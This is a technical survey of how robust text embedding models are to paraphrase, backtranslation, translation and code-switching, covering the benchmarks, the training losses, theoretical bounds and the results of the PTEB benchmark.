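# How robust text embedding models are to paraphrase, backtranslation and translation

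## What text embeddings are and how robustness to rewording is measured

A text embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. Search engines use these vectors to find documents that answer a query even when they use different words. Other systems use them to sort messages into categories, group articles by topic or spot duplicate questions. Chatbots often search a document collection this way before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In all of these settings, people express the same meaning in different words, and sometimes in different languages. A model is robust to rewording if the results that depend on its vectors stay as good when the wording changes but the meaning does not.

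### From a text to a vector

*On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that nearly all current models share. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model then computes a vector for each token, and this vector depends on the surrounding tokens. For example, the word "bank" should get different vectors in "river bank" and "bank account" (*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring*, 2026). Finally, a pooling step, often a plain average, merges the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text. This vector has the same number of entries, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, whether the text is a three-word query or a full page.

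Pooling does not give good embeddings without further training. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) averaged the outputs of BERT, a widely used language model, and compared the resulting similarities with human ratings of sentence pairs. Agreement was 54.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect, below the 61.3 from averaging older word vectors that ignore context. Further training on pairs of sentences raised BERT's agreement to 74.9.

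Embedding models turn each text into one vector to save computing time. The alternative is to feed two texts into a language model together and have it output a similarity score. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, that model has to process 49,995,000 pairs, which Reimers and Gurevych estimate takes about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Embedding the 10,000 sentences took about 5 seconds, and comparing the vectors took about 0.01 seconds more.

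The saving makes rewording harder to recognize. A joint model can match "strumming" in one text with "playing" in the other. An embedding model computes each text's vector separately, so it can recognize the rewording only if the two vectors are similar. On pairs of arguments about topics absent from the training data, the joint model scored 57.2 for agreement with human ratings, and the embedding model of the same size scored 50.7.

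The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so the result depends only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

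### Tasks, metrics and benchmarks

*MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which most work on embeddings now uses. The benchmark began with 58 datasets in 112 languages, covering eight types of task. Of the 33 models tested in the paper, none was best at everything. Because the benchmark fixes the datasets and metrics, scores for different models are directly comparable. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), it has become the de facto reference leaderboard.

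Five of the task types matter most here. In retrieval, the benchmark's name for search, the software embeds a query and every document in a collection, then ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to the query. Reranking does the same with a short list of candidates. Semantic textual similarity (STS) scores how alike two sentences are. The score is the cosine similarity of their vectors, and the benchmark compares it with human ratings, often on a scale from 0 to 5.

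Clustering and classification do not require computing cosines, but both work well only if texts of the same category lie in the same region of the space. For clustering, the k-means algorithm divides the vectors into as many groups as there are true categories. For classification, a simple statistical model (logistic regression) learns from the vectors of labelled examples and then predicts labels for new texts.

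Three metrics recur in the literature.

- nDCG@10, for search, compares the first ten results with the best possible ordering and gives more credit to relevant documents near the top.
- Accuracy, for classification, is the share of texts that get the correct label.
- Spearman correlation, for STS, measures how closely the order of the model's similarity scores matches the order of the human ratings.

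Researchers score reranking with mean average precision and clustering with v-measure. They usually multiply all of these scores by 100. nDCG@10 and Spearman correlation depend only on the order of the cosine similarities, so neither would change if every similarity in a test fell by 0.1.

*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. Running all of them takes a lot of compute, so the team also built smaller fixed benchmarks by repeatedly removing the task whose scores were most predictable from the remaining tasks, while keeping every task type. The English benchmark has 41 tasks and the multilingual one has 132. The English benchmark also leaves out popular datasets that developers often use for training, such as MS MARCO.

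What counts as a good score varies by dataset. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026) had people do 16 MTEB tasks and scored them with the same metrics as the models. The people averaged 77.6 and the best model 80.1. People did well at reranking and largely agreed with one another. They scored 49.2 at grouping scientific papers from arXiv by topic, and two annotators' groupings agreed no better than chance. A loss of a few points on a dataset like that is hard to interpret because the labels are in doubt.

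A more serious weakness of fixed benchmarks for this subject is that each text appears in only one wording. Developers tune their models against the same datasets for years, and some of the test texts end up in training data. A high score may then partly reflect familiarity with particular sentences. In response, Frank and Afli (2025) introduced the Paraphrasing Text Embedding Benchmark (*PTEB*), which uses a language model to reword MTEB datasets during evaluation, with new wordings on each run. They extended the method to eight kinds of change in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026).

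### Kinds of rewording

A transformation is any rewriting of an input text for a test, and the transformation model is the language model that writes it. A transformation is meaning-preserving if a competent reader would give the rewritten text the same label as the original, or judge the same documents relevant to it. The table shows five transformations of the sentence "A man is playing a guitar". The first four are examples from HTEB, and the code-switched sentence is made up.

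| Transformation | What the transformation model or a human writer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | rephrases the text in the same language | Someone is strumming a guitar. |
| Backtranslation | translates the text into another language and back | A man is playing guitar. |
| Same-target translation | translates every text in the test into one and the same other language | Ein Mann spielt Gitarre. |
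| Cross-translation | translates each text into its own randomly drawn language | Un hombre está tocando la guitarra. |
| Code-switching | mixes two languages within the text | A man is playing la guitarra. |

Preserving meaning is a matter of degree, even in this simple example. The paraphrase no longer mentions a man, and strumming is only one way of playing. Someone searching for guitar videos would not care, but the correct similarity score between the sentence and "A woman is playing a guitar" may well change. Whether a rewording keeps the meaning depends partly on the task, which is why the definition refers to labels and relevant documents.

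Same-target translation and cross-translation differ when a task compares texts. Suppose the other sentence in an STS pair is "A man is singing and playing a guitar". Under same-target translation both sentences become German, and the model has to compare German with German. Under cross-translation one may become German and the other Spanish, so the model must place two languages in a common space. The difference is smaller in retrieval and reranking, because Frank and Afli transform only the queries in HTEB, so a translated query is compared with documents in the original language under either procedure. They leave the documents unchanged because users' requests vary more than documents do, and because rewriting whole collections would take far longer. They caution that losses under translation measure sensitivity to a change of language, and do not count as a lack of robustness in a system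 that will only handle English.

Code-switching is common in ordinary life. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, cite an analysis of Microsoft Bing search logs in which mixed-language queries made up around 27% of traffic in the entertainment domain. For one of their two benchmarks, they rewrote English queries by hand to mix in Chinese or Japanese, and a second annotator checked each result, because no automatic metric reliably measures whether a mixed sentence sounds natural. For the other, CS-MTEB, a language model mixes languages in only the query for search tasks, one sentence of each pair for STS, and 10% of the document text for clustering.

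All five transformations are ordinary rewording, meaning that nobody chooses the new text for its effect on the embedding model. To create adversarial text, an attacker tries many edits and keeps those that break the model. Toolkits for this purpose, such as TextAttack, swap synonyms and alter characters. Suppose that nine out of ten rewordings of a query leave the search results intact and the tenth ruins them. Random rewording would then fail 10% of the time, which is the rate typical users will meet, but an attacker who can try all ten would succeed every time.

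*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tests natural variation in queries separately from deliberate attacks. The first set of tests covers five kinds of variation, including paraphrases produced by a paraphrasing model or by backtranslation. Another set covers corpus poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the document collection. Results on ordinary rewording are weak evidence of how well a model resists such attacks.

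### Embedding drift and score drop

There are two ways to measure a transformation's effect. Embedding drift is one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a text and its transformed version. It measures how far the vector has moved and requires no labels. Score drop is the original task score minus the score on transformed inputs, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Some researchers instead report it as a percentage of the original score. For example, a fall from 80 to 72 is a drop of 8 points, or 10%.

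A rewording with a smaller drift can cause a larger score drop, so drift cannot stand in for score drop. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the query vector points at 0 degrees, the one relevant document at 30 degrees and an irrelevant document at −40 degrees. The relevant document ranks first because its cosine similarity to the query is 0.866, against 0.766 for the irrelevant one. One rewording turns the query vector to −6 degrees, and another turns it to 20 degrees.

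| Direction of the query | Embedding drift | Similarity to relevant document | Similarity to irrelevant document | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (original) | 0 | 0.866 | 0.766 | relevant |
| −6° | 0.005 | 0.809 | 0.829 | irrelevant |
| 20° | 0.060 | 0.985 | 0.500 | relevant |

The rewording with a drift of about 0.005 reverses the ranking. The one relevant document drops to second place, so nDCG@10 falls 37 points, from 100 to 63. The other rewording has about eleven times the drift, but it widens the relevant document's lead, so the score doesn't fall.

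A query on one side of the line halfway between the two documents, at −5 degrees, gets the right document first, and a query on the other side gets the wrong one. Drift measures how far the query has moved, but not whether it moved towards that line or how close to the line it started. Real embeddings have many more dimensions and real collections have many more documents, so there are many such boundaries. A tiny movement can still make a query fail if other documents score almost as well as its best ones, while a query without such close competition can move a long way and still succeed.

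Large drift can also be harmless if all the embeddings move together. If the query and both documents are rotated together so that each turns by 90 degrees, each has a drift of 1, but the angles between them and the ranking stay the same. Same-target translation could in principle have this effect on STS pairs, where both sentences change language, but not in a search test that translates only the query, because the document embeddings don't move.

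### Why invariance is not enough

A model can have zero embedding drift and still be useless, so drift alone is not an adequate measure of robustness. If a model gives every text the same vector, no paraphrase or translation changes its output. But every document then has a cosine similarity of 1 to every query, so a search engine has no basis for ranking them, and a classifier using these vectors can only give every text the same label.

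Measuring the drop in score doesn't reveal the problem with this model either. On a test with two equally common labels, its accuracy is 50% both before and after rewording, so the drop is zero.

In *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, Wang and Isola (2020) name two properties a good embedding needs. Alignment means that matching items, such as a text and its paraphrase, get nearby vectors. Uniformity means that vectors spread out over all directions, which preserves information about how texts differ. They measure alignment by the average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² over matching pairs x and y (the exponent can vary), where f(x) is the embedding of x scaled to length 1. For vectors of length 1, this squared distance is exactly twice the embedding drift. They measure uniformity by the logarithm of the average of exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²)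 over randomly drawn pairs, where t is a positive constant. Lower values are better for both measures.

The constant model scores 0 on both alignment and uniformity, which is the best possible value for alignment and the worst for uniformity. A model that assigned each text a random direction would spread its vectors well but place a paraphrase far from its original, so it would do well on uniformity and badly on alignment.

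Real models fall between these extremes. If rewording lowers one model's score from 60 to 59 and another's from 85 to 80, the first has the smaller drop, but the second still scores 21 points higher on the reworded texts and is probably the better choice for that task. A score drop is therefore informative only alongside the original score, and preferably also alongside a test of whether the model still separates texts when a small edit changes the meaning.

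## How training decides which changes a model ignores

Developers turn a language model into an embedding model by training it further on positive pairs, which are texts whose embeddings should be close together. A pair can be a question and a passage that answers it, or a sentence and its paraphrase. The model learns to ignore whatever regularly differs within the pairs. For example, training on English sentences and their German translations teaches it to ignore which of the two languages a text is in. If the pairs contain no spelling mistakes, training does little to teach the model to ignore them.

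### The contrastive loss

Most developers train with a contrastive loss. This number is low when each text lies closer to its positive partner than to a set of other texts, called negatives. The negatives are often just the other texts that the software happens to process in the same batch. In the standard form, InfoNCE, the loss for one text is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) ) ]

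Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the text and its partner, and sᵢ is the similarity between the text and the i-th negative. The temperature τ is a small positive constant that controls how much differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction works like the probability of picking the partner from a set containing it and the negatives, so the loss approaches 0 as the partner's similarity rises further above every negative's. Without the sum over negatives, the fraction would equal 1 for any model, even one that gives every text the same vector.

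Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s⁺/τ) gives an equivalent form:

loss = log [ 1 + Σᵢ exp((sᵢ − s⁺)/τ) ]

Only the gaps between similarities matter to the loss. Suppose the temperature is 0.05 and a text has similarity 0.8 to its paraphrase and 0.4 to each negative. Each negative then adds exp(−8), or about 0.0003, to the sum. The table compares this case with variations.

| Similarity to the paraphrase | Negatives | Loss |
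|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 at similarity 0.4 | 0.0003 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 at similarity 0.4 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 at similarity 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 at similarity 0.4 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 1 at similarity 0.75 | 0.31 |

With a single negative, moving the paraphrase closer to the original would lower the loss by almost nothing, even though the paraphrase still has an embedding drift of 0.2. With a thousand negatives, it would lower the loss noticeably. But the loss is no higher at a drift of 0.5 than at 0.2 if the negatives are correspondingly further away. Training therefore requires the paraphrase to be closer to the original than the negatives are, by a margin that grows with the number of negatives, but doesn't require the two embeddings to be identical.

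In the last row, one near miss adds slightly more to the loss than a thousand unrelated texts. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which are wrong answers that look right. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Qwen3 Embedding* for a family of open models from Alibaba, and they also use the other queries and documents in the batch as negatives. Some of those will happen to match the query, and the loss would push them away from it. To limit this, their formula leaves out any text whose similarity to the query exceeds the labelled partner's by more than 0.1. This protects matches that the model already scores high, but a valid rewording that it scores low still counts as a negative, and training pushes it further from the query.

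### Content and style

Alignment and uniformity, the two properties that Wang and Isola measure, come out of this loss. Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives M grows, the average loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(y)] + E[ log E[ exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) ] ]

where E denotes an average, x and y are partners, x′ is a randomly drawn text and f(x) is the embedding of x scaled to length 1. The average over partners is lowest under perfect alignment, and the part with random texts is lowest under perfect uniformity, provided some model can achieve that. In this ideal limit, the drift between training partners would be zero. Real training falls short of it. The distance from the limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/√M, and no model can be perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform on pairs made from a finite dataset, because perfect alignment leaves only finitely many distinct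 vectors.

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied what information an ideal model would keep. They assume that each observation x is a function of content variables c and style variables s, x = g(c, s). Its partner has the same content, but some of the style variables have changed. They consider an encoder that minimizes the squared distance between partners' outputs minus the entropy of its outputs. Entropy measures how spread out the outputs are, so subtracting it favors uniformity. They proved that the best such encoder keeps all the information about content and nothing else.

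If content were meaning and style were wording, this would guarantee complete robustness to rewording. But the proof needs strong assumptions:

- The function g is smooth and invertible, and the variables are continuous.
- Content never changes between partners, and every style variable sometimes does.
- The encoder's output has exactly as many dimensions as there are content variables.
- Training finds the best possible solution with unlimited data.

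Text violates several of these assumptions, because words are discrete and paraphrases often change the meaning slightly. The number of dimensions also matters. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave an encoder more dimensions than there were content variables, the extra dimensions encoded style. Nobody knows how many dimensions a text embedding needs to represent meaning.

The theorem also defines content as whatever the pairs leave unchanged. If a medical training set always repeats "myocardial infarction" in both texts of a pair, the term itself is content, and those pairs don't train the model to place "heart attack" near it.

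An embedding can contain traces of style even when training has separated content from style, because style is sometimes partly predictable from content. In simulations, the encoder's output explained about 7% of the variation in style when the variables were independent and 80% when style depended on content. Legal vocabulary is likewise partly predictable from a legal topic.

### Shared words as a shortcut

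Even when both members of every training pair share the same meaning, a model may learn to match them by an easier feature. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found this with computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object. When each pair consisted of small crops of the same picture, the embeddings predicted the background colour perfectly but the kind of object only at chance level. The two crops shared a background colour, so the encoder could match them on that alone. When the crops' colours were also distorted, it no longer could, and the embeddings predicted the kind of object perfectly and hardly reflected the background colour.

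In text, shared words could play the same role as the background colour. A crude model might record only which words occur in a text. For two sentences of five distinct words each, its cosine similarity would be the number of shared words divided by five. The table shows this model's loss on "A man is playing a guitar", again at temperature 0.05.

| Positive partner | Negatives | Loss |
|---|---|---|
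| Someone is strumming a guitar. | 1,000 sentences with no shared words | 0.006 |
| He strums an acoustic instrument. | 1,000 sentences with no shared words | 6.9 |
| Someone is strumming a guitar. | A man is selling a guitar. | 4.0 |

The word-matching model does almost perfectly when partners share words with the text and negatives don't. Training on such data does little to teach a model more than word overlap. Matching words fails when partners have no words in common with the text, or when hard negatives share many words with it but differ in meaning.

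This is a hypothesis for text embeddings. The image experiment shows that the same kind of loss can produce shortcuts, but large language models encode a lot about synonyms before this training begins, so they may not need the shortcut.

### Learning to ignore the language

In the same way, a model can learn to ignore which language a text is in, with translations as positive pairs. Google trained LaBSE, for example, on 6 billion translation pairs in 109 languages by having it pick the correct translation from a set of candidates.

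The other main route is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, start from an English teacher T and a multilingual student S. For each English sentence e and its translation t, they minimize

‖T(e) − S(e)‖² + ‖T(e) − S(t)‖²

averaged over the batch. The term with S(e) makes the student copy the teacher's English embeddings, and the term with S(t) moves the translation to the same point. The loss needs no negatives, because the teacher's vectors are already spread out. Unlike the contrastive loss, it reaches zero only when the translation coincides with the original.

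Their student model was XLM-R, a language model pre-trained on text in 100 languages. They compared its similarity scores with human ratings of sentence pairs, including pairs in the same language and pairs in two different languages.

| Training of XLM-R | Pairs in one language | Pairs across two languages |
|---|---|---|
| none after pre-training | 42.7 | 17.8 |
| English sentence pairs | 75.3 | 55.6 |
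| distillation with translations | 82.0 | 77.9 |

Training on English pairs alone carried over well to pairs of Spanish or Arabic sentences, but it did not give sentences and their translations similar embeddings. The survey *LLMs are Also Effective Embedding Models* (2024) describes multilingual language models as aligning languages implicitly, without translation pairs. XLM-R's low scores on pairs that mix languages suggest that this implicit alignment was not enough, at least in that older model.

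The student needs more translated text for some languages than for others. With 1,000 translated sentences, a student scored 71.5 on English–German pairs and 48.4 on English–Arabic pairs. With several hundred thousand, it scored 80.4 on English–German and 78.0 on English–Arabic.

LaBSE shows how closely the changes a model ignores depend on its training pairs. It was better than Reimers and Gurevych's distilled model at finding exact translations in large collections (93.5 against 88.6), but much worse at rating sentence pairs across languages (73.5 against 83.7). In one example, a German sentence gives the dates and city of the 2014 Youth Olympics, while an English one mentions only the year and China. The distilled model gives them a high similarity, whereas training a model to pick out exact translations would favor a lower one.

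LaBSE also had a language bias. When Reimers and Gurevych pooled pairs from ten language combinations into one test, its score fell 1.3 points below its average on the separate tests, while the distilled model's fell only 0.1. The contrastive loss may explain part of this. If German sentences score 0.2 lower in similarity to any English sentence simply because they are German, and all the candidate translations are German, then the correct translation and the negatives lose the same 0.2. The gaps between them stay the same, and so does the loss. The distilled model's loss, the squared distance to the teacher's vector, does penalize such a shift. But the choice of loss cannot be the whole explanation, because mUSE, which also learned by picking out translations, though alongside other tasks, lost only 0.2 points.

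Distillation can pass on the teacher's weaknesses because the student learns to copy the teacher's vectors. If the teacher places two English paraphrases far apart, the student learns to place their translations far apart too.

### Current training recipes

Developers now combine these methods and use language models to generate much of the training data. For Qwen3 Embedding, Zhang and colleagues had a language model generate about 150 million pairs in many languages, including translations and sentence pairs for similarity rating. They trained first on these pairs, then on about 7 million labelled pairs and 12 million of the generated ones. Leaving out the generated data lowered the smallest model's average score on the multilingual benchmark from 64.3 to 61.2.

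The later stage used generated pairs only if their cosine similarity was above 0.7. This filter removes bad pairs, but it probably also removes good paraphrases to which the scoring model gave too low a score. A model would learn the most about unusual rewording from those paraphrases.

Akram, Sturua and colleagues (2026), in *jina-embeddings-v5-text*, train small models by combining distillation with task-specific contrastive losses, and found that this worked better than either method alone. The teacher is the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model, according to Jina AI's model card, *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026), so the student may inherit its blind spots. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *F2LLM-v2*, also use distillation, with 60 million public training samples and support for more than 200 languages. In the usage example on CodeFuse's *F2LLM-v2-8B* page, an English answer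 and its Russian translation have nearly the same similarity to an English question (0.825 and 0.821), though this is a single example chosen by the developer.

Some recipes distil similarity scores instead of vectors. *Granite Embedding Models* (2025) describes a student model that learns to match the teacher's distribution of scores over several passages. Where a dataset has no hard negatives, the developers delete or swap parts of the correct passage to show the student how much a small edit should affect the score. According to *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), KaLM-Embedding-V2 combines score matching with a contrastive loss. If the scores pass through the same exponential formula as in InfoNCE, a shift common to all candidates cancels here too, so matching scores protects less against language bias than matching vectors does.

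### What a proven bound covers

Training theory describes ideal models. Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau (2023), in *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers*, instead proved limits on how far a vector can move when someone replaces k of the n words in a text. They studied older methods, including TF-IDF, which gives each word an entry that grows with its frequency in the text and its rarity in the collection. For TF-IDF vectors scaled to length 1, and for small enough k, the distance moved is at most

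4 · √(m · v_max / v_min) · D^(1/4) · √(k/n)

Here m is the highest number of times any word occurs in the text, and D is the number of distinct words in it. The rarity weight v_max is the largest in the dictionary, and v_min is the smallest among the text's words. For doc2vec, an early neural method, they proved a similar bound in which the distance grows in proportion to k/n.

The bounds support the intuition that changing a few words matters less in a longer text. When Catellier and colleagues replaced five random words in film reviews of increasing length, the largest shift in the embedding shrank about as fast as the theory predicted.

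The bounds are no help for a thorough paraphrase. TF-IDF entries are never negative, so two vectors of length 1 are at most √2, or about 1.41, apart. In the most favourable case, a text of 100 different words with equal rarity weights, the bound is 1.26 for one replaced word and 1.79 for two, which already exceeds the largest possible distance. The doc2vec bound applies only while the share of replaced words stays below some constant. Catellier and colleagues note that the embedding of a text with every token replaced could be anywhere.

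Counting replaced words is also a poor way to measure rewording. "Today he plays guitar" and "He plays guitar today" differ in all four positions but have identical TF-IDF vectors. The theorems don't cover paraphrases with a different number of words. The bounds are the same whether the new word is a synonym or reverses the meaning, so they limit sensitivity to any small edit, including those a good model should respond to.

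### Predictions for the experiments

The theory predicts the direction of each effect but not its size. It also concerns idealized models, so a failed prediction would be evidence that the theory doesn't apply to current models, not that its proofs are wrong. Five of its predictions are specific enough to test.

- Changes that resemble a model's training pairs should cost least. Translation should therefore hurt English-centred models much more than multilingual ones, and distant or poorly covered languages should cost more than German or Spanish.
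- If models rely on shared words, a paraphrase that replaces most words should cost more than a backtranslation that keeps them. A one-word edit that reverses the meaning should also move the vector less than a thorough paraphrase does. A model that reliably does the opposite is not relying mainly on word overlap.
- The same drift should do more damage where many candidates lie close together, as in a large document collection, than where a few categories lie far apart.
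- A language bias should show up mainly when candidates in several languages compete. A multilingual model could do well in separate tests of each language pair and still rank documents in the query's language too high in a mixed collection.
- Replacing a fixed number of words should move the embedding of a long text less than that of a short one, if modern models behave like the older methods in this respect. Short search queries would then be the most fragile inputs.

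## Benchmarks reworded by paraphrase

In the Paraphrasing Text Embedding Benchmark (PTEB), a language model rewrote the texts of fifteen English datasets, and the scores of five embedding models fell by 2.72 points on average. On a multilingual set, the average fall was 1.21 points. The losses differ widely between tasks, and one of the five models lowers the English average for a reason that probably has little to do with robustness.

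### How PTEB makes its paraphrases

When a benchmark's texts are reworded, someone or something has to check that the meaning stays the same. Frank and Afli wanted a language model to do most of this checking, so they first had to find one whose judgments agree with people's. They had three open models rate the sentence pairs in nine English STS datasets, which already contain human similarity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5. The models were Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), OpenAI's gpt-oss (20 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (32 billion), all of which run on a consumer graphics card.

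Gemma had the highest Spearman correlation with the human ratings, at 83.2, compared with 80.9 for Qwen3 and 80.0 for gpt-oss. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma reached 82.8, but the 1-billion-parameter version reached only 33.3.

The judge's correlation of 83.2 is slightly lower than the 84.9 that the best embedding model in the study achieves on the same data, so the judge is not much more reliable than the models it helps to test. It is probably better at judging paraphrases than at the task overall, because all three judges made smaller errors on pairs that people had rated 4 or higher, where a good paraphrase should score. The judges did worse on long texts, with an average correlation of only 64.5 for sentences of 20 words or more.

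Frank and Afli then compared the same three models as paraphrasers, with Gemma as the judge. They also measured how much each model changed the wording, using edit distance. Edit distance is the number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Turning "A man is playing a guitar" into "Someone is strumming a guitar" takes three edits, and the longer sentence has six words, so the edit distance is 0.5.

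| Paraphraser | Seconds per text | Edit distance | Similarity to the original (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.27 | 0.81 | 4.26 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 1.24 | 0.55 | 4.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.35 | 0.63 | 4.39 |

Gemma was chosen as PTEB's paraphraser, although its paraphrases scored lowest for similarity, because it changed far more words and was much faster. Since Gemma had rated its own paraphrases, three other models rated them too, and their average ratings were between 4.22 and 4.68. Using Gemma makes PTEB a fairly severe test, because paraphrasers that change more words tend to cause larger score drops.

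For the benchmark, Gemma rewrote 20 datasets in 25 languages six times, each time with a different random seed. In retrieval tasks, it rewrote only the queries. Human raters checked samples in eight languages other than English and rated their similarity to the originals at 4.05 out of 5 on average.

The averages barely depend on which paraphrases Gemma produces. On eight of the nine English STS datasets, the standard deviation across the six runs was below 0.8 points for every model. On the ninth, a set of biomedical sentences called BIOSSES, it reached 2.2. Rewording Gemma's prompt in three different ways also made little difference, as one embedding model's STS scores stayed within 0.92 points of each other.

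### A model that seems to lose nothing

The table shows the English results, averaged over seven kinds of task with equal weight.

| Embedding model | Original texts | Paraphrased texts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 69.59 | 66.02 | 3.58 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 67.68 | 63.93 | 3.74 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 62.99 | 59.82 | 3.17 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 62.07 | 59.09 | 2.98 |
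| embeddinggemma-300m | 49.38 | 49.24 | 0.15 |

When the texts are paraphrased, four of the five models lose about the same amount and keep their ranking. The fifth, a small model from Google, loses almost nothing, but it starts nearly 13 points below the next model and is still about 10 points behind after paraphrasing.

That low starting point is suspicious. The developers' own report, *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), gives much higher scores for the same model on the same datasets.

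| Dataset | Task | Developers' score | PTEB's score on original texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | classification | 91.45 | 85.83 |
| STS12 | STS | 79.32 | 63.53 |
| AskUbuntuDupQuestions | reranking | 62.95 | 48.53 |
| ArguAna | retrieval | 71.54 | 29.65 |
| RuBQ (Russian) | reranking | 71.26 | 22.62 |

Across the English STS datasets, the developers report an average of 83.6, compared with 69.3 in PTEB. A general difference in scoring can't explain this gap, because the two papers report almost the same STS average for mxbai-embed-large-v1 (84.4 in *EmbeddingGemma* and 84.43 in PTEB). Something probably went wrong with this one model. The developers ran it with the task instructions from its documentation, while Frank and Afli say they used each model's own instructions where available. A wrong instruction or an incompatible software version could produce such a gap, but the cause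 is unclear.

The pattern is consistent with vectors that still contain useful information but have unreliable cosine similarities. A classifier can partly compensate for this but search can't, which would explain why the search scores collapse.

PTEB gives no good reason to call the model robust, because its small average drop comes from tasks on which paraphrasing raised its low scores, such as ArguAna (up 3.40) and the tweet pairs of TwitterSemEval (up 4.87). It lost more than 4 points on two datasets where it works well. On Banking77 it lost 4.67 points, not far from the other models' 5.80 to 6.33. On AmazonCounterfactual, a classification dataset from the multilingual set, it had the highest original score of the four models tested (90.51) and the largest drop (4.40). Google has since replaced it with the model described in *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026).

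Without embeddinggemma-300m, the average English drop is 3.37 points instead of 2.72, which is the better estimate of how much these paraphrases lower the score of a properly working model.

### Losses by task

Leaving out the suspect model changes the results on some tasks much more than on others. The multilingual column covers four models, including embeddinggemma-300m, and has no summarization dataset.

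| Task | English, all five models | English, without embeddinggemma-300m | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 5.79 | 6.08 | 3.24 |
| STS | 3.89 | 4.45 | 2.67 |
| Summarization | 3.58 | 3.28 | – |
| Clustering | 3.09 | 4.25 | 1.26 |
| Retrieval | 1.30 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Reranking | 1.16 | 1.54 | −0.50 |
| Pair classification | 0.64 | 1.52 | 0.20 |
| Average | 2.72 | 3.37 | 1.21 |

Classification scores fall the most in both sets. The English dataset is Banking77, in which models sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. The models make few mistakes on the original questions, so a six-point drop is large relative to their error rate. Paraphrasing nearly doubled the error rate of qwen3-embedding-8b, from about 7% to 13%.

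Each row except STS uses a single English dataset, so the order of the tasks is uncertain. ArguAna is an unusual retrieval test because its queries are whole arguments and the task is to find the best counterargument. Its small drop is therefore weak evidence about the short queries people type into search engines. The amount of rewriting also differs between tasks, since Gemma rewrote both sentences of an STS pair but only the query in retrieval.

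Within the STS task, scores fell by 10.47 points on STS12 and by an average of 3.1 on the other eight English datasets. On the original STS12 texts, qwen3-embedding-8b scored highest of the five models, with 81.41. On the paraphrases it scored 67.21, behind e5-mistral-7b-instruct and mxbai-embed-large-v1.

### Keywords and text length

Frank and Afli suggest that classification suffers most because it relies on particular keywords, which a paraphrase removes. This is plausible, since the word "top-up" in a customer's message nearly identifies the category, while "adding money to my account" could belong to several. But Frank and Afli did not test this hypothesis. They could have checked whether the new errors are concentrated in paraphrases that lost a category's typical words, or whether restoring those words corrects the classification.

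An alternative explanation is that, with 77 closely related categories, even a small movement of the vector may take a question across a boundary. If so, a dataset with few categories should lose less. AmazonCounterfactual has only two categories, for whether or not a review describes something that did not happen, yet it lost 3.24 points, the most of any dataset in the multilingual set. This is some evidence that closely related categories don't explain the whole loss, though the two datasets also differ in language and subject.

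The other explanation is that replacing a word may distort the embedding of a nine-word sentence more than that of a long article, because each word contributes more to the sentence's meaning. Frank and Afli base this on "qualitative observations" of the paraphrases, not on a measurement of how much individual words matter. They do report the average length of the texts in each STS dataset, which allows a rough test.

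| STS dataset | Words per text | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| STS17 | 8.7 | 4.79 |
| STS13 | 8.9 | 1.83 |
| STS14 | 9.2 | 3.99 |
| SICK-R | 9.6 | 2.85 |
| STSB | 9.9 | 4.52 |
| STS15 | 10.6 | 2.63 |
| STS12 | 10.9 | 10.47 |
| BIOSSES | 22.8 | 4.52 |
| STS22 | 461.0 | −0.53 |

Only STS22, which consists of news articles, supports the idea that longer texts lose less when paraphrased. Among the other eight datasets, length explains very little of the difference in losses. STS12 lost four times as much as STS15, though their texts are almost the same length. BIOSSES has texts more than twice as long as those in the other seven, yet it lost more than most of them. The rank correlation between length and drop is about −0.1 over all nine datasets. Without STS22 it is about +0.3, slightly the opposite of what the idea predicts. With so few datasets, neither correlation is distinguishable from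 zero.

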